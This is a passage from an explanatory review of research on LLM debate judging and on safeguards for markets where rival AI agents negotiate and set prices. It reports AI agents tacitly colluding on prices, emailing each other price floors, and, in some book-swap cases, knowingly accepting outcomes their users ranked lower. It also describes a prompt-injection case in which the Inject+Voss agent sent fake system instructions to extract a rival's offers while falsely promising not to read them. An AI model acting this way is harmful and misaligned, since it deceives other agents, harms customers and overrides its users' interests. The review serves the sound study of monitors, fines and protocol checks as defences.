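*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses a simpler version of this method. It has debaters swap sides and averages each one's win rate over both sides, so a rate above 50% means the debater is more persuasive than its opponent. It measures the judge's accuracy in debates between identical copies of a debater, which have no skill gap.

Swapping sides can also help when nobody knows the right answer. A user can run the debate twice, reversing the sides the second time, and accept the verdict only if the judge picks the same answer both times. With a skill ratio of 3, the judge is right both times in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of cases and wrong both times in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so verdicts that agree are right 90% of the time. The figure is also 90% for equally skilled debaters, because the skill advantage cancels out when the sides are swapped. Their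 verdicts agree more often, though, in 62.5% of cases instead of 50%. The calculation assumes that the judge errs independently in the two debates, which would not be true of a judge whose firm misconception led to the same mistake twice.

Changing who speaks first corrects only for a judge that favours the first or last speaker, so it doesn't replace having the debaters swap sides. Carro and colleagues avoided this order bias by having both debaters write at the same time. Jiang and colleagues had each model defend only its own answer, so their results can't separate the strength of the evidence from the skill of the debater.

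Jiang and colleagues tested only one of the arguments for and against mixing developers directly on mixed pairs, namely that some models give way too easily. The claims that fewer shared errors, less tacit agreement and unequal persuasiveness affect a judge's accuracy are inferences from other settings or from theory. A round robin with swapped sides could test these claims if it included questions that both models get wrong. Mixing developers would help if the judge were more accurate after mixed debates than, on average, after debates between copies of each model.

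Until someone runs that test, a firm would do better to choose a critic by its ability than by its developer, since a critic from the proposer's own developer may be more able than one from a rival. The firm can use questions with known answers to check whether the critic tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge still does its own checking after hearing the critic.

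## Rules and safeguards for markets of rival agents

A judge can reject a bad answer after a debate, but a deal between two agents may bind their owners as soon as the agents accept it. Safeguards for markets must therefore work before or during the negotiation, or let someone undo the damage afterwards.

### Where agents already trade

Large companies already use agents to negotiate with suppliers. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) lists Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as examples, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) adds that the terms are binding. Both articles mention agents only on the buying side, so people probably still negotiate for most of the suppliers.

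It is less clear how much these agents decide alone. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic’s Project Deal* (2026), the agent from Pactum, the firm Walmart uses, assists with negotiations but doesn't lead them, while PYMNTS describes agents that close deals themselves. The difference matters because a person who approves each contract can catch a price the agent should have refused.

Some tricks work on agents but probably not on people. In the MIT competition, an agent called Inject+Voss sent messages that looked like system instructions. In them, it asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. Inject+Voss did see it, and became one of the competition's high performers. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that has dealt safely with people will be safe with other agents.

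Trade between consumers' agents is at an earlier stage. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times* story on Anthropic and law firms, says AI companies are starting to consider letting personal agents negotiate with each other over prices, customer-service disputes and pay.

Agents built by different companies also need a common way to reach each other. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in April 2025, lets one agent find another, give it a task and exchange messages with it. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) report in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, and cite PayPal's agent services for merchants as an example of its use in real transactions. The number of adopters is weak evidence of how much rivals trade, since a company can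 also use A2A to connect its own agents.

A2A includes signed identity cards that make it harder for one agent to impersonate another. But neither protocol checks whether a deal is good, so an agent can receive a genuine offer from a known seller and still accept a price beyond its owner's limit.

### Written bans and automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested two ways of stopping sellers from colluding. In their market, two firms each make two products and decide every round how much of each to produce. The price of a product falls as the firms make more of it:

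price = 100 − total quantity / 2

Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the product that is cheaper for one firm is more expensive for its rival. If each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If the firms divide the market, so that each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

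The agents couldn't send each other messages, so any division of the market was tacit. They played under three sets of rules:

- **No rules.** Each agent simply tried to maximise its profit.
- **Written ban.** The prompt also contained a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division.
- **Enforcement.** A monitoring program, which used no language model, looked for signs of collusion such as heavy specialisation or both firms changing output in the same direction at once. It responded first with a warning, then with fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and in the last resort with a temporary ban from the market. Firms could reduce their fines by returning to competitive behaviour. Every round, both agents saw a notice with their status, the penalties and how to recover.

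The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. At the competitive outcome, a firm's cheaper product makes up 64% of its output. A share above about 84% was enough for a score of 4. Each score in the table is an average over 15 runs.

| Firms | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
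|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The share of runs with severe collusion was 50% without rules, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforcement. The ban's overall effect was small enough that it could be due to chance.

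Pairing models from different developers made little difference. Without rules, the mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and the same-model pairs 2.98, a gap that could be due to chance. With enforcement, both averaged about 1.8. Requiring competing firms to use different developers' models would not have helped in this market.

Grok's score fell under the written ban and GPT-5 Mini's rose, so the ban may have affected models differently, but 15 runs are too few to be sure. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, an instruction against tacit collusion lowered GPT-5 Mini's prices almost to cost. A company therefore can't assume that a ban that works in one market will work in another, even with the same model.

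Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect of enforcement with a simple condition. A firm has no reason to collude if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

Here the extra profit is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356 per round. The first fine is 35% of 1,800, or 630, so it removes the incentive only if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. The second fine is 1,350, so a 26% chance is enough. Raising the fine can make up for a monitor that misses many cases.

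However, the threat of penalties was rarely enough on its own. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. A real version would need someone to handle a steady stream of cases and appeals.

The researchers also judged the monitor by the same behaviours it penalised, specialisation and dominance, which favoured the monitor. Lower scores show that the agents adapted to it, but not that customers paid less. Profits were 16% lower than without rules, but some of that reduction came from the fines themselves. Thresholds would be harder to set in a real marketplace, because the researchers knew the competitive outcome and an operator usually wouldn't. A monitor like this could also fine a firm that specialises just because it is much better at making one product.

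It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the agents under enforcement received notices with new advice every round, while those under the ban saw the same text throughout. Testing the notices without the fines would separate the two effects.

Changing the market itself may work too. Garra compared a warning, a profit penalty and the addition of another active seller. Adding a seller had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with the extra seller. Prices that low may not last if sellers lose money, but the result suggests that a marketplace should make it easy for new sellers to join before it relies on warnings.

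### Fixed formats and checks on messages

Agents can also negotiate in a fixed format, with separate message types for offers, acceptances and refusals. A program can then check each message before it reaches the other side. Albayaydh and Zhao designed such a system to run on top of A2A. It blocks messages that break the rules, for example by changing the deadline, and flags suspicious ones, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one.

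The test was a negotiation over 100 units each of two goods, A and B. The first agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the second values A at 1 and B at 2. Giving each agent all of the good it prefers produces the maximum total value, 400. Splitting both goods evenly produces 300, or 75% of the maximum, even though it looks fair.

The table shows the average share of the maximum that pairs of agents achieved when they reached a deal, with standard deviations in brackets. Each figure covers up to 30 negotiations between copies of one model.

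| | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% (10) | 76% (15) | 78% (8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% (9) | 84% (7) | 83% (6) |

The fixed format helped the larger model, Llama 4 Scout, but the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly did better than an even split. Albayaydh and Zhao stress that checking made results more consistent for both models. For Llama 4 Scout, the change is so small that it could be due to chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the checks mostly removed variation that the fixed format had introduced. Both versions of the format brought the deal rate to 100%, but it was already at least 90% in free conversation.

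A second test shows that an auction format can't guarantee that agents will bid what an item is worth to them. Three agents bid in secret for an item they value at 90, 65 and 40. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidding exactly what the item is worth is always safe. When Llama 4 Scout valued the item at 90, it bid 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. It still won every time because the next bidder valued the item at only 65. Against a rival bidding 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth buying, and against a rival bidding 95, a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss.

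Both models come from Meta, and no mixed pairs took part, so the evidence is too weak to recommend this system for a market of rival agents.

A simpler check would have prevented some of the failures in earlier sections. Before an agent's offer reaches the market, a program run by the agent's owner could compare it with the owner's limit and block it if it breaks that limit. This would have stopped all the loss-making sales to o3 in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, however persuasive o3's messages were. The owner has to run the check because a marketplace could do so only if it knew everyone's limits.

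A format that allows only numbers would also block tricks like the one Inject+Voss used. But agents bargaining over many terms may need words to find out what the other side wants. Liang and Xu found that removing messages can also shift prices in favour of buyers or sellers, depending on the model.

Rules can also control when an agent may decide. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) proposes an exchange for personal agents. Its strictest setting makes a buyer collect every offer before choosing. That could reduce the tendency to take the first offer, which Bansal and colleagues found in every model they tested. *LLM-X* tests the exchange only with scripted programs, so its effect on language models is unknown.

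### What agents learn about each other's limits

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether more openness works as a safeguard by varying how much they told each agent about what a deal was worth to the others. They didn't tell any agent which models it faced.

The paper's clearest result comes from an auction with three buyers and three sellers, all running the same model. Each agent submits one price and can't revise it. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. In one version, agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, while in the other they knew the exact values and costs. The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade the agents achieved.

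| | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

An invented example shows how this can happen. A buyer values an item at 100, and it costs the seller 60. If neither knows the other's exact figure, the buyer bids 85, the seller asks 75, and they trade at 80. If both know, the seller asks 90 because the buyer could pay 100, and the buyer bids 70 because the seller could accept 60. They don't trade, and a gain of 40 is lost. The auctions mostly went wrong in this way. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs that the auction formed would have produced over 99% of the possible gain if they had all traded.

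Mixed groups had the same problem. Erdogan and colleagues paired Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1 with each other, and all six pairings lost 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points when agents knew the exact figures. They did not include Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.7 in these pairings, so it's unclear whether those two would lose as much against other developers' models as against copies of themselves.

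Agents sometimes do better when they are shown exact values. When two agents swapped goods, exact values reduced the gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but raised them from 72.1% to 85.6% for Sonnet 5. With ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models did better with exact values, and GPT-6 Sol's result hardly changed. An agent gains more from knowing what the other side wants when there are more possible swaps.

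Sharing exact limits can also let whichever agent makes the offer take nearly all the surplus. In a sale with one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 as the seller took 97.3% of the surplus when it made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer did. When the agents could exchange six messages, the seller's shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. A marketplace that shares limits should therefore allow counter-offers.

Another option is to give the exact values to a mediator that proposes a deal for both agents to accept or refuse. In the swapping experiment, a mediator with full information came close to the maximum gain. But that mediator's goal was to maximise the total gain, while a real one might favour whoever pays for the service.

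Bichler and colleagues found that hiding rivals' prices from pricing agents brought prices down. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) warns that permissive rules on sharing information can help firms collude, while overly strict ones can discourage useful cooperation. Public prices help customers find the cheapest seller, so hiding them altogether could do more harm than good.

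### Competition law when there is no agreement

Competition law in the US and the EU bans rivals from agreeing on prices, but it generally allows a firm to watch a rival's prices and decide on its own to match them. The agents in Vending-Bench Arena emailed each other price floors and accepted them, which would look like ordinary price-fixing if real companies did it. Lee's sellers exchanged no messages, so an investigator would find high prices but no agreement.

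A shared service can also connect sellers who never speak to each other. The law firm Bristows gives the example of RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents. Landlords allegedly used it to pool private data, and its recommendations allegedly aligned rents across competing properties. RealPage settled the case with promises about its future conduct. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued report on algorithmic pricing*, competition authorities in the G7 countries have identified such schemes as a risk.

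Using the same developer's model doesn't automatically put two competitors in this position. In the experiments described here, the developer didn't pass one seller's private data to another. If a developer did, or trained a pricing agent on its customers' confidential data, the comparison with RealPage would be much closer.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that several businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using these algorithms as part of a conspiracy, or pressuring others to adopt the prices they recommend. It probably would not apply to four sellers that each chose a model without any agreement or pressure.

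The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, so a firm can't avoid liability by blaming its software. This rule settles who is responsible for an illegal agreement, but it doesn't make independent price-matching count as one.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has published research on AI agents, which, according to the legal news site Lexgo, highlights the overlap between competition and consumer law. Consumer law could cover harm that doesn't involve collusion, such as a restaurant's agent inventing reviews.

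In a background note for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Thiemann (2025) discusses whether authorities, instead of looking for intent, could ask if a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its system's behaviour, and examine how it designed and supervised the system. Thiemann also mentions a right for authorities to audit AI systems after harm has occurred.

Lee's results show why it would be hard to predict prices in a market with agents from several developers. DeepSeek sellers kept prices higher alongside Gemini sellers than among copies of themselves. A firm that had tested its DeepSeek agent only against copies could truthfully say that it didn't expect such high prices. Authorities could therefore ask firms to test pricing agents against the models that their competitors are likely to use. These tests would soon go out of date and would miss unusual combinations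 of models, but they would make it harder for firms to claim that they didn't expect high prices.

Assigning blame would be harder still, because the seller that keeps prices high may earn less than the one that follows it. A fine based on extra profit would then be largest for the follower, even though it charged customers slightly less than its rival. Fining the leader instead would punish a firm for setting a high price on its own, which the law usually permits.

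Investigators would have more to read with language model agents than with older pricing software. Garra suggests that regulators may need to examine agents' instructions and written reasoning as well as their prices and code. But the instructions may look innocent. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, an ordinary reminder not to undermine profitability was enough to raise prices, and a court could hardly treat that reminder as proof of a plan to collude.

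### What an agent owes its user

Clients can expect loyalty from a lawyer who negotiates for them, but the lawyer must also follow rules on how to treat the other side. Developers are still working out equivalent duties for agents, so Anthropic has been consulting law firms. 凤凰网 gives more detail, citing people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment.

Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its user. An agent that asks before every offer saves its user little effort, but without any checks it could commit them to an expensive mistake. A sensible compromise might be to require approval only above a set amount or when the other side introduces a new term. Anthropic is also considering how suspicious an agent should be of its counterpart, and wants agents to be sceptical without becoming paranoid.

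The company has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. This could help settle disputes over whether an agent exceeded its authority. If the other side could also read it, the document would have to leave out the user's reservation price, or the agent would lose much of its bargaining power.

An agent's loyalty to its user can conflict with fairness to others even when the stakes are small. 凤凰网 reports that some of the more cooperative agents in Anthropic's book-trading experiment knowingly accepted books that their users ranked lower so that every participant would get a book. Many users might approve of this at an office book swap, but they probably wouldn't when buying a house. An agent should therefore know whether its user wants it to make such sacrifices, rather than decide for them.

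Loyal Agent Evals tests agents against legal standards, starting with fiduciary duty, the obligation to put a client's interests first. Its April 2026 run covered 40 consumer scenarios and seven business ones. The project also treats a provision of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most US states have adopted, as a minimum protection that a company's terms of service can't remove. Under certain conditions, the provision lets people cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's automated agent and had no chance to correct it. This helps a person who types 10 instead of 1, but it is much less clear that it would help someone whose own agent struck a bad bargain.

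Users would also need to know which model represents them, since the participants in Project Deal mostly didn't notice when they had a weaker one. A model's name would mean little to someone who doesn't follow AI, so published test results would be more helpful, especially if they included how often the agent broke its limit.

Albayaydh and Zhao point out that a company could replace the model behind an agent and change how it negotiates without anyone noticing. Any disclosure should therefore name the exact model version, and the company should repeat the tests whenever that version changes.
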